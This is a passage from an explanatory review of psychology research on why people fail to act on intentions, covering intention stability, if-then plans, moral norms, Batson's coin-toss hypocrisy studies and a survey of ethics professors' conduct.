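Difficulty also matters, although people's estimates of it may be unreliable. The modest moderating effect of perceived control varied widely between the studies that Hagger and colleagues analysed, all from two laboratories. Sheeran and Webb suggest that the evidence is mixed because people overestimate difficulty. Conner and Norman cite Sheeran and Webb's article for the view that people *underestimate* it. Either mistake would weaken the link between perceived and actual control. Actual obstacles probably explain why intentions predict health behaviour less well among people in more deprived circumstances, who have less money and time to act on them.

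Telling other people about an intention can make a person more or less likely to act on it. Peter Gollwitzer and colleagues found in 2009 that when an intention serves a person's identity, having other people notice it makes the person less likely to act. Their explanation was that the recognition already makes people feel they are the sort of person they wanted to be. Yet programmes that ask for public commitments have produced small to medium increases in conservation behaviour (d = 0.26 to 0.58). These findings could both hold if people expect others to check whether they kept a commitment, but don't expect this when others merely notice an intention.

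### Stable and unstable intentions

Intentions can change, which the discussion so far has left out. A person who no longer intends to do something hasn't failed by not doing it. Researchers measure how often intentions change by asking people the same question at least twice.

Conner and Godin (2007) compared people with stable and unstable intentions across seven studies of physical activity. Intention and behaviour correlated at 0.60 when stability was one standard deviation above average, and at 0.27 when it was one below. The variance explained falls from 36% to 7%, and on the binomial effect size display the split narrows from 80 against 20 to about 64 against 36. No other moderator has such consistent support. Stability made a significant difference in 10 of the 13 tests that Rhodes and colleagues reviewed. In one study, intentions to eat healthily predicted changes in diet six years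 later better if they had stayed the same for six months.

Some of this contrast follows from the definition of stability. If in March Rosa intends to donate but she has dropped the idea by May, her March answer could hardly predict a donation in June. The finding also gives an estimate of how much of the gap comes from such changes, and the difference between 0.27 and 0.60 suggests a good deal. Stability may also reflect other things, such as steadier jobs or health, since nobody assigned people to have steady intentions.

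Stability also seems to explain why several other qualities of an intention matter. Sheeran and Abraham found in 2003 that people followed through more when they were certain of their intention, expected to regret not acting, or saw the activity as part of who they were. Once Sheeran and Abraham took stability into account, these differences disappeared. The next section examines some studies in which people who felt morally obliged to act also followed through more.

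Studies that question people every day find that their intentions vary a lot. Jekauc and colleagues cite one in which 71% of the variation in daily intentions to be active was within the same person rather than between people. They argue that the usual research design is therefore unsuited to the question. A correlation across a group doesn't show that Rosa is more likely to act in a week when her own intention is stronger. She might still go, out of habit, in a week when she hardly cares, and working late might make her miss a week when she cares a lot.

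Stating an intention once doesn't directly show how stable it is. Certainty is the closest substitute researchers can measure at the time, but Sheeran and Webb judge it a weaker indicator than stability.

### If-then plans and their rivals

The best-known remedy is to add a plan to the intention without changing the intention itself. A person decides in advance how to respond to a particular moment or obstacle, in the form "If X happens, then I will do Y." Gollwitzer calls this an implementation intention. Since Rosa's donor centre closes before she leaves work, hers might be "If next month's rota comes out, then I will ask for an afternoon off and book a donation."

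According to Sheeran and Webb, the plan has two effects. The person notices the moment more readily because they have already pictured it, and they respond with less deliberation, somewhat as they would from habit, because they have already linked the response to the moment. Plans should therefore help most when people forget or miss opportunities, and less when they have changed their minds.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 studies in 2006 and found that people who made such plans did better than people who had only formed an intention (d = 0.65). This is roughly equivalent to success rates of 65% against 35%, and is nearly twice the effect on behaviour that Webb and Sheeran found from strengthening intentions. Sheeran co-wrote both meta-analyses and the 2016 article that recommends the method, so independent comparisons would be useful. Keeping track of progress, for instance in a diary,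 is less efficient. Across 138 interventions, a very large increase in monitoring (d = 1.98) changed behaviour by d = 0.40.

Albarracín, Fayaz-Farkhad and Granados Samayoa (2024) object that reviews of if-then plans compare them with a control group and not with other methods, so these reviews can show that planning works, but not that it works better than training or a shorter journey to the clinic. Their own review, *Determinants of behaviour and their efficacy as targets of behavioural change interventions*, gathers meta-analyses from many fields and ranks interventions by what they target.

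They report odds ratios, which divide the odds of acting with the intervention by the odds without it. An odds ratio of 2 means that the odds double, which the review wrongly explains as people being twice as likely to act. The last column below converts the averages into numbers of people, assuming that 30% would have acted without the intervention.

| What the intervention tries to change | Average odds ratio | Share who act, if 30% would have anyway |
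|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.11 | 32% |
| Beliefs | 1.43 | 38% |
| Injunctive norms | 1.53 | 40% |
| Behavioural skills, including if-then plans | 1.99 | 46% |
| Attitude to the behaviour | 2.09 | 47% |
| Descriptive norms | 2.20 | 49% |
| Social support | 2.53 | 52% |
| Habits | 2.65 | 53% |
| Access | 4.89 | 68% |

The review does not include intention among its targets, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Webb and Sheeran. It does fit the evidence on inclined abstainers. Informing people has almost no effect on average, while making the act easier to perform has the largest effect. For Rosa, that might mean a donor centre that stays open in the evening, so she wouldn't need the afternoon off.

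The ranking is a poor guide to if-then plans. On the same scale, Gollwitzer and Sheeran's estimate would be an odds ratio of about 3.3, second only to access. The average of 1.99 is lower because it also covers other kinds of skills training, such as rehearsing how to refuse a drink. The average for access also combines very different policies, including alcohol taxes, with an odds ratio of 5.92, and small business loans, which had no measurable effect on women's control of household spending. Different teams tested these interventions on different people and behaviours, so some of the ranking may reflect how hard each behaviour was to change. Albarracín and colleagues call for trials that test several targets against one another.

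## Speeding, smoking, gloves and exercise: when a moral norm makes an intention more predictive

The social psychologist Shalom Schwartz argued in *Normative influences on altruism* (1977) that people help others partly because they feel obliged to follow norms they personally hold. His theory, known as norm-activation theory, also sets out to explain why this sense of duty often fails to lead people to help. It holds that a norm affects behaviour only when a situation activates it.

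### How an obligation arises and how people avoid it

Suppose Rosa hears that the hospital in her town is short of blood. Before she feels obliged to give any, she has to recognise that patients may suffer if people like her don't give. She also has to accept some responsibility for this, instead of leaving it to the hospital or other donors. If she believes that healthy people ought to give blood, she will then feel that she ought to give some herself. De Groot and Steg (2009), in *Morality and Prosocial Behavior*, call these steps awareness of consequences, ascription of responsibility and personal norm.

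Once Rosa feels obliged to give blood, she would be breaking her own moral rule if she did nothing. But donating would take an afternoon's leave and mean facing a needle. She can avoid both donating and breaking her rule by going back on an earlier step. She might deny the consequences ("hospitals always find blood somewhere") or her responsibility ("plenty of donors live nearer than I do"), or decide that one donation is useless when the shortage is so large. Schwartz thought that people can neutralise an obligation in these ways before they act, and so never feel that they have broken a rule. Rosa could stay at home and still sincerely agree that healthy people ought to give blood.

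### Appeals for bone marrow

Schwartz (1970) tested the theory on bone marrow donation, which is unpleasant for the donor and usually helps a stranger. *Elicitation of moral obligation and self-sacrificing behavior* describes a field experiment with 144 adults. It varied how strongly an appeal stressed the need and the reader's personal responsibility, as well as the odds that a volunteer would face the burdens of donating. More people volunteered when the appeal stressed their responsibility.

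Stressing the need was less reliable. It increased volunteering when the odds of incurring the costs were 1 in 1,000, but when they were 1 in 25, the strongest description of the need produced the fewest volunteers. Schwartz suggested that people refuse when they feel an appeal is putting illegitimate pressure on them. The experiment supports the theory's account of activation, since randomly varying the appeal changed how many people volunteered, but it doesn't show that the volunteers were the people with the strongest norms.

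He examined that in *Normative explanations of helping behavior* (1973). A mailed questionnaire measured people's sense of obligation to donate marrow to a stranger and their general tendency to accept or deny responsibility. Three months later, 132 women who had answered it received a letter, apparently from an unrelated source, asking them to join a pool of potential donors. Women with a stronger sense of obligation were substantially more likely to volunteer if they tended to accept responsibility, but the strength of that obligation made no difference among those who tended to deny it.

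The women's stated intentions to donate didn't improve the prediction once Schwartz had taken account of norm and responsibility together. Schwartz and Tessler (1972), in *A test of a model for reducing measured attitude-behavior discrepancies*, found a similar pattern in an earlier survey of 195 adults. Attitude, personal norm and perceived social pressure explained more than half of the variance in intentions to donate six kinds of transplant, but together they predicted who volunteered for marrow donation months later no better than the personal norm alone. In both studies the researchers recorded replies to an appeal, which is better than asking people afterwards whether they had helped. But joining a donor pool is only a promise, and some of the volunteers might have withdrawn when a hospital called.

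*Explanations of the Moderating Effect of Responsibility Denial* (1980) favoured the view that people deny responsibility to defend themselves against the bad consequences they expect from breaking their own norms. It rejected two other explanations, that these people have weaker values or that they think about their values less. In the study, as De Groot and Steg describe it, 141 students could volunteer time to read to blind children. Students who tended to deny responsibility offered little time whatever their norms.

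Denial seems to weaken only norms that require people to act. In *Effects of Negative Personal Norms on Helping-behavior* (1982), women who felt morally obliged *not* to give the requested help helped less than women with no norm, and a tendency to deny responsibility did not change this. Under the theory, this may be because someone who feels obliged to refrain can comply by doing nothing, which takes little sacrifice, so they have no reason to explain the obligation away.

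### Does denial weaken the norm or disconnect it?

In Schwartz's studies, people who denied responsibility still held the norm, but it didn't predict their behaviour. Other researchers treat the theory as a causal chain, in which awareness of consequences makes people feel responsible, responsibility makes them feel obliged, and obligation makes them act. If the chain is right, people who deny responsibility won't report a strong obligation, so their answers will show that they are unlikely to help, whereas in Schwartz's version they may report a strong obligation and still not help.

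De Groot and Steg compared the two accounts in five studies and mostly found support for the chain. In one study, 112 residents of Groningen rated energy policies. Those who felt more responsible for energy problems found the policies more acceptable (standardised weight 0.40), but this weight fell to 0.17 once the analysis included their sense of obligation. Feeling responsible therefore seemed to increase acceptance mainly by making people feel obliged. It did not change how closely obligation and acceptance were related.

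These studies measured acceptance of policies and other prosocial intentions. Rating a policy as acceptable requires no sacrifice at the time, so respondents had little reason to deny responsibility. In Osterhus's (1997) study of 1,128 households, norms led to participation in an energy conservation programme only where people felt responsible. The two accounts are compatible, since responsibility could help to create a sense of obligation and also determine whether people act on it. But evidence about intentions can't rule out that people deny responsibility when the time comes to act.

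### Three claims about moral norms

That a moral norm "predicts behaviour" can mean several things, and the equations of the theory of planned behaviour help to separate them. The moral norm, M, enters the equation for intention as w₆M, and the equation for behaviour as two further terms:

B = w₄I + w₅C + w₇M + w₈(I × M)

If w₆ is above zero, the norm helps predict who forms an intention. If w₇ is above zero, the norm predicts behaviour directly, even among people with equally strong intentions. If w₈ is above zero, people with stronger norms follow their intentions more closely.

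There is good evidence that moral norms help predict intentions. A meta-analysis by Rivis, Sheeran and Armitage (2009), *Expanding the Affective and Normative Components of the Theory of Planned Behavior*, found that moral norms explain another 3% of the variance in intentions after attitude, perceived social pressure and perceived control. The relation was stronger in younger samples and for behaviours with a moral dimension. Blood donation seems to be one of these behaviours, since *Modelling antecedents of blood donation motivation among non donors* lists moral norm among the most important correlates of the intention to donate.

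An extra 3% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.17 between intention and the part of the moral norm that the standard predictors do not account for, or roughly a 59–41 split on the binomial effect size display. This correlation understates the norm's total relation with intention, because people who think an act is right usually also have a favourable attitude to it, and the analysis attributes the overlap to attitude.

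Rivis and colleagues found much less support for a direct effect on behaviour. Moral norms influenced behaviour through intention, which makes their effect on it small. In the invented example from the start, Rosa's intention was 0.2 and her predicted behaviour was −0.12. If her sense of obligation is two standard deviations above average, w₆ is 0.2 and the other weights stay the same, her intention rises by 0.4, from 0.2 to 0.6. Her predicted behaviour then rises by 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, from slightly below average (−0.12) to slightly above (0.04).

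The marrow study is one exception, since norms predicted volunteering and intentions added nothing. In another, Gaston Godin and colleagues found in 2003 that a moral norm predicted which single heterosexual adults kept using condoms over two years, even after allowing for intention. Neither finding shows whether norms strengthen the link between intention and behaviour, the question that bears most directly on the gap.

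### How Godin, Conner and Sheeran tested the link

Godin, Conner and Sheeran (2005), in *Bridging the intention-behaviour 'gap'*, proposed that researchers had underestimated moral norms by looking for a direct effect. They expected an intention to predict behaviour better when a person formed it because the act seemed right, rather than because it seemed useful or pleasant. They argued that a moral norm is closer to a person's core self than an estimate of costs and benefits, so people put more effort into acting on it.

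They reanalysed five existing data sets, two on exercise and one each on smoking, speeding and universal precautions, which are the routine measures, such as wearing gloves, that protect health workers from infection. The group sizes they report imply about 800 participants in total, with 76 to 283 in each set. They later added a sixth set of 56 students.

None of the questionnaires asked people why they intended to act, so the researchers inferred their reasons from the scores. They compared each person's intention score with their attitude score and their moral norm score. They called the intention morally aligned if it was closer to the moral norm score, and attitudinally aligned if it was closer to the attitude score. The scores below are invented, on scales from 1 to 7.

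| Person | Intention | Attitude | Moral norm | Distance from attitude | Distance from norm | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 6 | 4 | 7 | 2 | 1 | Moral |
| Ben | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 3 | Attitudinal |
| Carl | 2 | 6 | 1 | 4 | 1 | Moral |

Ana is the sort of person the researchers had in mind, because her intention to act comes more from believing it is right than from liking the idea. Carl's case shows a weakness in the method. He likes exercise well enough, but he feels no duty to do it and doesn't intend to. The rule still puts him in the moral group because his intention and his moral norm are both low.

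Between 53% and 78% of participants in the five sets counted as morally aligned. That is surprising for exercise, which Godin and colleagues suspect most people do not see as a moral issue. People like Carl may be part of the explanation. The researchers checked their grouping by testing whether the norm predicted intention better than attitude did in the moral group. It did in four of the five sets, the exception being the one with the largest moral group. The check is weak, though, because they had put people in that group for having similar norm and intention scores.

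### What the interaction term shows

The researchers then tested whether intention predicted behaviour better in the moral group, using a regression of this form:

B = b₀ + b₁I + b₂G + b₃(I × G)

G is 1 for people with morally aligned intentions and 0 for the rest. When G is 0, the last two terms disappear, and each extra unit of intention predicts b₁ more units of behaviour. When G is 1, it predicts b₁ + b₃ more. The interaction coefficient, b₃, is therefore the difference between the two slopes.

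Suppose B is the number of journeys out of 20 on which a driver keeps to the speed limit, and I is in standard deviations from the average. With invented values of 10 for b₀, 2 for b₁, 0 for b₂ and 3 for b₃, the equation predicts:

| | Weak intention (I = −1) | Average intention (I = 0) | Strong intention (I = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attitudinally aligned | 8 journeys | 10 journeys | 12 journeys |
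| Morally aligned | 5 journeys | 10 journeys | 15 journeys |

Intention predicts behaviour much better among the morally aligned drivers, for whom the predictions range from 5 to 15 journeys, compared with 8 to 12 for the other group. But the two groups keep to the limit equally often on average, and morally aligned drivers with weak intentions speed more than anyone else. A positive interaction therefore shows that intentions are more predictive in the moral group, not that its members behave better. A norm could also matter a great deal even where researchers find that it has no direct effect.

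Godin and colleagues found a significant positive interaction for smoking, speeding and universal precautions, but not in either exercise dataset. People like Carl could have contributed to the positive results. People who don't intend to act almost never do, so a group with many of them could show a close link between intention and behaviour even if nobody acted from duty.

### The students who thought exercise was a moral issue

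The researchers had not expected exercise to be different. They reasoned that moral alignment should matter only to people who regard the behaviour as a moral issue, and tested this with the sixth data set. The 56 students at the University of Sheffield rated their intention to exercise at least six times in the next two weeks, whether they had "a moral obligation" to do so, and whether exercising that often was a moral issue. Two weeks later they reported how many times they had exercised.

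Across the whole sample, moral alignment made no significant difference, as in the two earlier exercise samples. The researchers then divided the students by how much they saw exercise as a moral issue. The interaction was significant among the 18 who saw it more that way (a standardised coefficient of 0.67) but not among the other 38 (0.22).

Only 20 of the 56 students had morally aligned intentions. Among those who also saw exercise as a moral issue, intention predicted behaviour very closely, with a coefficient of 0.92, compared with a non-significant 0.40 among the rest. Judging by the reported significance levels, the 0.92 seems to come from about seven people. The difference between the interactions in the two parts of the sample was significant (p = 0.028), but only on a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would give a p-value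 of about 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Godin and colleagues call their evidence strong. The three positive results reasonably support the idea that morally aligned intentions predict some behaviours better than other intentions do. The condition that people must see the behaviour as moral is plausible and fits Schwartz's theory, but it depends on one very small sample, and the researchers proposed it only after finding no such effect for exercise.

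### Twenty behaviours and six reasons

Mark Conner, who worked on the 2005 study, later led a broader test, *Basis of Intentions as a Moderator of the Intention-Health Behavior Relationship* (Conner, McEachan and colleagues, 2016). The researchers sent adults in England three postal questionnaires, a month apart, about 20 health behaviours, including speeding, smoking, exercise, flossing and drink-driving, and 366 people completed all three.

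Participants rated each behaviour on six possible bases for an intention: how useful it was, how pleasant it was, how much they would regret not doing it, whether others approved of it, whether others did it, and whether not doing it would be morally wrong. The researchers then calculated how closely each rating tracked each person's intentions across the behaviours. People had a strong moral basis for their intentions if they most strongly intended the behaviours they thought it wrong to neglect.

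When the researchers analysed all six together, only regret made a significant difference. Each extra point of intention multiplied the odds of the healthier behaviour by about 1.69 among people whose intentions were weakly related to regret (one standard deviation below average), and by about 1.87 among people one standard deviation above average. This difference is modest, but it remained after the researchers allowed for past behaviour, confidence and the stability of intentions.

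A moral basis had no such effect. The estimated interaction was slightly in the opposite direction (odds ratio 0.91, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 1.03). Even at the top of that interval, a one-standard-deviation increase in moral basis would raise the effect of each point of intention on the odds by only about 1%. The study was therefore large enough to rule out all but a very small benefit, at least for a moral basis measured this way.

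The result does not directly contradict Godin and colleagues. They compared people's reasons for one behaviour at a time, while Conner and colleagues measured a general tendency across 20 behaviours and acknowledge that they could not tell whether a basis mattered more for some than for others. The 20 included flossing and taking vitamins, which probably few people feel morally obliged to do. If a moral norm helps only with behaviours that people see as moral, averaging across all 20 would hide much of the effect. Even so, the larger study does not support a general rule that moral intentions are more reliable.

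### Is anticipated regret the moral norm by another name?

Anticipated regret is the regret that people expect to feel if they don't act, or if they do something they shouldn't. Rivis and colleagues found that anticipated feelings of this kind add 5% to the variance explained in intentions, more than moral norms do. Another meta-analysis, *Anticipated regret as an additional predictor in the theory of planned behaviour* (2008), reports a correlation of 0.47 with intention in 25 studies and 0.28 with behaviour in eight. Rivis and colleagues concluded that the effect on behaviour passes through intention, whereas the 2008 analysis also found a direct effect, though with data from only 2,035 people.

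Regret and obligation are hard to separate when the behaviour is plainly moral. If Rosa thinks it would be wrong not to give blood, she probably also expects to feel bad if she doesn't. In Schwartz's theory, expecting to feel bad about breaking one's own norm is part of what makes the norm effective. Godin and colleagues also allow that a felt obligation may be anticipated regret or guilt, in which case people act to avoid a punishment rather than because the norm expresses who they are.

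If so, the analysis of 20 behaviours may have underestimated the effect of moral norms. Holding regret constant would remove much of the route by which a norm could affect behaviour, so the moral basis would seem to have no effect even though it was the source of the regret. But people can also regret things that have nothing to do with morality, such as missing a dental check-up and getting toothache. The questionnaire asked only whether respondents would feel regret, so the results can't show which kind mattered. Across the 366 participants, the moral basis and the regret basis correlated at only 0.33, so they were related but far from identical.

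Researchers can manipulate regret more easily than a moral norm, and experiments suggest that it affects behaviour. According to Conner and colleagues, Sandberg and Conner (2009) changed attendance at cervical screening by asking women about the regret they would feel if they missed it. In a later experiment on exercise, the same researchers found that such questions worked only when they came before the questions about intention, which suggests that people have to think about regret while forming the intention. These experiments are better evidence of a cause than any of the correlations with moral norms, although a woman who would regret missing a screening may be thinking of her health rather than a duty.

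### When moral people report on their own behaviour

Like Conner and colleagues, Godin and colleagues relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and the usual distortion in self-reports could be worse for moral intentions. Someone who has said that speeding is against their principles would have more to be ashamed of if they sped than someone who merely finds slow driving sensible, so they have more reason to remember, or to claim, that they kept to the limit.

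This could produce the 2005 result even if both groups drove the same way. Morally aligned drivers who intended to keep to the limit would report that they had done so, and intention would therefore correlate more closely with *reported* behaviour in their group. A speed recorder in the car would show whether the difference was real for driving, and an observer on the ward could check the same for glove use. Schwartz's marrow studies and Corey's study of cheating both avoided this problem. Norms predicted volunteering in Schwartz's studies only among people who accepted responsibility, and attitudes barely predicted cheating in Corey's.

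These studies didn't assign people moral or non-moral intentions either, so a shared cause such as conscientiousness could explain the results. Both papers call for experiments that change the basis of people's intentions and then measure what they do.

### Environmental behaviour

Hagger and Hamilton (2025), in *Progress on theory of planned behavior research*, describe a growing number of meta-analyses of health behaviour that support the standard theory's predictions. But the standard theory doesn't include moral norms, so its success doesn't show that moral intentions are more predictive than others. Saving energy or recycling may be a fairer test of this than flossing, because their benefits go mainly to other people.

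Moral norms are difficult to distinguish from attitudes in this field. Kaiser (2006), in *A Moral Extension of the Theory of Planned Behavior*, surveyed 1,394 German residents about conservation and found that attitudes and moral norms shared 89% of their variance in one survey and 100% in the other. Anticipated guilt still helped explain who intended to act. A later study by Chan and Bishop found a correlation of 0.60 between moral norms and attitudes, or only 36% shared variance, so the overlap appears to depend on the questions and the method.

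The scoring method of Godin and colleagues would not work where the overlap is as large as in Kaiser's study, because an intention can't be meaningfully closer to a norm than to an attitude if the two are the same thing. Godin and colleagues dealt with this by dropping questionnaire items until intention, attitude and norm formed separate clusters. This makes the scores easier to compare but may leave out people's most typical reasons, which are both moral and practical.

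Zaikauskaitė, Butler and colleagues (2022) tried to change moral judgement directly in an experiment reported in *Hunt–Vitell's General Theory of Marketing Ethics Predicts "Attitude-Behaviour" Gap in Pro-environmental Domain*. They gave 557 Americans a set of environmental dilemmas, varying whether the act was right in itself (the deontological side) and whether its consequences were good (the teleological side). These changes affected participants' judgements of how ethical the conduct was, but not what they intended or did afterwards. The researchers concluded that the gap lay between attitudes and intentions, not between intentions and behaviour.

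This need not conflict with the finding of Rivis and colleagues that moral norms help to predict intentions, because people can judge an act right without feeling obliged to do it. In Schwartz's terms, the participants may have recognised the consequences without accepting responsibility for them. A single session that changes people's moral judgement is also a much weaker influence than a norm they have held for years.

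Zaikauskaitė and colleagues also describe a 2010 study by Severson and Kahn, who interviewed children aged 7 to 12 living near orchards. Most said using pesticides in farming was wrong, but most also accepted their use in the local orchards. Some believed the pesticides were safe for people, and others pointed out that the orchards gave their families jobs.

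## Batson's coin toss and the ethics professors: endorsing a norm without following it

Researchers who rely on self-reports can't tell whether a moral norm improves people's behaviour or only how they describe it. In the 1990s C. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, avoided this problem by giving students a small temptation in private and recording what they did.

### The task and the coin

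Each participant had to assign two tasks, one to herself and one to another student she would never meet. On one task, every correct answer earned a ticket in a prize raffle. The other task earned nothing, and the instructions described it as rather dull. She was told that the other student would think chance had decided, but no other student existed, and she chose alone in a room.

In the first version, which Batson and his colleagues published in 1997, about 80% of participants took the raffle task for themselves. When the researchers asked them afterwards, hardly any said this was the most moral choice. In another version, the instructions added that most people thought it fairest to give both students an equal chance, for instance by tossing a coin, and the researchers supplied a coin. Ten of the 20 participants tossed it, and nine of them ended up with the raffle task. Most of those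 who didn't toss it also took the raffle task.

A fair coin should have given the raffle task to about five of the ten. The chance of winning nine or more of ten fair tosses is 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Nobody can say which participants cheated, since some of the nine must have won honestly, but the total gives an estimate of how many losers overruled the coin. If everyone who wins the toss keeps the raffle task, and a share *h* of the losers takes it as well, then the share of tossers who end up with it is

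s = ½ + ½h

and so h = 2s − 1. With s at 0.9, h is 0.8, which means that four out of five losers took the good task anyway. Ten people are too few to fix this figure closely. But in later studies by the same group between 85% and 90% of tossers took the good task, which puts h between 0.7 and 0.8.

People can overrule a coin without quite admitting it to themselves, by tossing again or by deciding after the toss which side stood for what. Those who took the good task after tossing rated their conduct as more moral than did people who took it without tossing. In *Moral hypocrisy: addressing some alternatives*, Batson, Thompson and Chen tested whether the higher ratings came from people who had won the toss honestly, and found no support for this explanation. They also found no support for the idea that people falsified the result because they weren't thinking about social standards at the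 time.

Batson asked these participants about morality only after they had chosen, so strictly speaking they did not break a stated intention. Some may have adjusted their answers to suit what they had done. But choosing to toss the coin was a kind of stated intention, because there is no point in tossing it except to abide by the result.

### What the mirror changed

Batson called the motive behind this behaviour *moral hypocrisy*, the desire to appear moral while avoiding, if possible, the sacrifice that being moral requires. His participants were alone, so they had to want to appear moral at least to themselves. They could manage this by misperceiving what they had done as fair, or by not comparing it with their standard of fairness.

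*Moral Hypocrisy: Appearing Moral to Oneself Without Being So*, which Batson's group published in 1999, describes three studies designed to separate these possibilities. In one, the researchers labelled the coin to make clear which side gave the good task to whom. The results were still unfair, so misperception was not the main reason. In another, some participants sat facing a mirror, which psychologists use to make people more self-aware and so more likely to compare their conduct with their standards. Among participants who tossed the coin, about half of those facing the mirror took the good task, as expected from a fair coin, compared with about 85% of those without one. The groups were small, and a result so close to half is partly luck, but the comparison suggests that most people had been avoiding comparing their conduct with their standards rather than misreading the coin.

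In the third study, when the researchers had not drawn participants' attention to a moral standard before they acted, the self-awareness produced by a mirror no longer made them act more fairly. Instead, they adjusted their standards to match their behaviour, and acted less morally. Self-awareness seems to help only people who already have a definite standard in mind. When people are asked about their principles after they act, their answers may therefore match their conduct because they have changed their principles to fit it.

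### Hypocrisy, weak will or self-deception

The same 90% could come from people who sincerely meant to be fair. A student tosses the coin intending to abide by it, loses, pictures half an hour of dull work and gives in. This is weakness of will, and it resembles the conflicts between what people want to do and what they think they ought to do that lead them to invent excuses. It fits the behaviour well but the ratings less well, because someone who knows she has just given in to temptation should think worse of her conduct, and the tossers thought better of theirs.

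A paper from outside Batson's group tests this more directly. *Moral hypocrisy: impression management or self-deception?* reports three studies with 256 participants who played dictator games, in which one person divides money and the other has no say. In the last study, people were willing to let an apparently fair coin decide the payoffs only if they could fudge the result. This is hard to explain as weakness of will, because someone who gives in to temptation only after losing a toss has no reason to care beforehand whether they can cheat. The researchers also concluded that hypocrites do not deceive themselves, since these participants seemed to know what the coin was for. In the first two studies, hypocrisy was associated with stronger conformity values, which suggests a wish to look moral to others.

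The mirror result fits poorly with that conclusion, because a person who cared only about other people's opinion would have little reason to toss more honestly in front of a mirror, unless it made her feel watched. The philosopher Sie (2015) argues, more charitably, that people in Batson's experiments care so much about morality that they deceive themselves about their motives or misjudge what the situation requires of them. If they did not care, they could take the raffle task without tossing the coin.

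Different accounts may fit different participants. Some may plan to cheat while others drift into it, and we can't tell them apart from a group percentage. The dictator-game evidence makes it unlikely that weak will explains most of the cheating, at least when money is at stake. It is less clear whether the remaining hypocrites deceive themselves, which matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Self-deceivers might behave more fairly in front of a mirror or after a pointed question, while people who are managing an impression will do so if someone checks the toss.

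### What ethics professors endorse and what they do

Batson's students may never have thought hard about fairness, so perhaps their principles were shallow. Professional ethicists think about right conduct for a living. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, asked whether this makes them behave better than other professors, or at least more consistently with their stated views.

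They set out four possibilities. On what they call the booster view, reflection leads people to moral truths, and people then act on them. Alternatively, people might discover the truths but not change their behaviour. Or people might use their skill at argument to rationalise, adjusting their principles to suit their conduct, which would make them consistent but no better. Finally, reflection might affect neither principles nor conduct.

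In early 2009 Schwitzgebel and Rust sent a questionnaire to 980 professors in five American states, and 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. Respondents rated various acts on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, then answered questions about their own behaviour. The researchers could check some of those answers against the membership list of the American Philosophical Association, state voting records with the names removed, and the professors' replies to three emails that the researchers had written to look as though they came from students.

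| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating the meat of mammals as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Rated regularly giving blood as good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Reported giving blood in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |
| Rated having no organ-donor mark on one's licence as bad | 60% | 56% | 42% |
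| Reported having the mark | 68% | 65% | 69% |
| Rated not consistently answering student emails as bad | 83% | 83% | 85% |
| Answered, of three test emails | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 |

The three groups disagreed most about meat. Ethicists were three times as likely as professors outside philosophy to call eating it bad, but the difference in how many had eaten it the previous evening was small enough to be due to chance. Among female philosophers born in 1960 or later, 81% rated eating meat as bad, compared with 7% of male non-philosophers born before 1960. Yet 38% of those women had eaten meat the previous evening, as had 37% of all other respondents. There were only 27 such women, so their exact percentages are unreliable.

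Views and conduct were related, however. Across all groups, 27% of those who rated eating meat as bad had eaten it the previous evening, compared with 47% of the rest. Ethicists were also more likely to say that they ate no mammal meat (27%, against 13% of professors outside philosophy). Although ethicists as a group hardly differ from their colleagues, an ethicist who thinks eating meat is wrong is more likely to avoid it than one who doesn't.

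People can think it good to give blood without feeling obliged to, so many of the apparent failures in the table are not failures to follow a norm. Rating an act as *bad* comes closer to endorsing a norm against it. The figures on meat and emails are therefore stronger evidence than those on blood that people endorse norms without following them.

The wording mattered even more with charity. Respondents' ratings of how good it was to give away 10% of one's income did not correlate with the share of income they said they had given. When the survey asked instead what percentage the typical professor should give, the answers predicted reported giving, with correlations of 0.62 for professors outside philosophy, 0.46 for other philosophers and 0.33 for ethicists. The principle of compatibility predicts this, since the second question and the behaviour were both expressed as percentages of income.

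The ethicists' lower correlation is some evidence against the idea that reflection makes people consistent. Among those who didn't answer zero, ethicists thought a typical professor should give 5.9% and reported giving 3.7%. Non-philosophers set the standard at 4.8% and reported giving 3.6%, so the ethicists fell further short of the standard they set. Schwitzgebel and Rust also promised half of the professors that they would donate $10 to charity for each completed survey. The offer made no difference to the ethicists, 59% of whom replied either way, while the other philosophers' response rate rose from 59% to 67%.

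Voting showed the opposite pattern. Ethicists voted about as often as the other groups, but their approval of voting correlated at 0.36 with their official voting records, compared with 0.14 for other philosophers and 0.01 for professors outside philosophy. When Schwitzgebel and Rust combined all the issues, the average correlation between moral rating and conduct was 0.20 for ethicists, 0.24 for other philosophers and 0.16 for other professors, and these differences were well within chance. On a seven-point index of good behaviour, the groups scored 4.4, 4.3 and 4.5.

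### What the professors said about themselves

About half of the professors claimed to answer every student email. Schwitzgebel and Rust could properly check 122 of them, and only 31% of those had answered all three test emails. As a group, the 122 answered about 65% of the test emails. Some respondents later said they had taken "student" to mean a student whose name they recognised, which would excuse part of the shortfall.

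Professors who thought it worse to neglect student emails also reported answering more of them, with a correlation of 0.26 overall and 0.38 among ethicists. But those who rated neglect as bad replied to 63% of the test emails, about the same as the 61% for those who rated it as neutral or good. Three emails are a crude measure of any one professor's habits, which would weaken a correlation but shouldn't hide a difference between the two groups' averages.

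Here a moral norm predicted what people *said* they did but had almost no relation to what they did. The same distortion could explain the results of Godin and colleagues. It doesn't affect every behaviour. Nearly all the professors who claimed to have voted in the 2008 presidential election had done so, and those with full records slightly understated how often they voted. But among philosophers missing from the Philosophical Association's membership list, 44% of the ethicists and 39% of the others claimed to be members.

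Schwitzgebel and Rust also counted suspicious answers, such as claiming to give blood every year but reporting a last donation several years ago. Such an answer can be an honest mistake, but philosophers who gave two or more of them rated answering surveys dishonestly as morally worse than other philosophers did. Asking people how much they value honesty would therefore have been a poor way to identify the reliable respondents.

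### Replications in Germany and China

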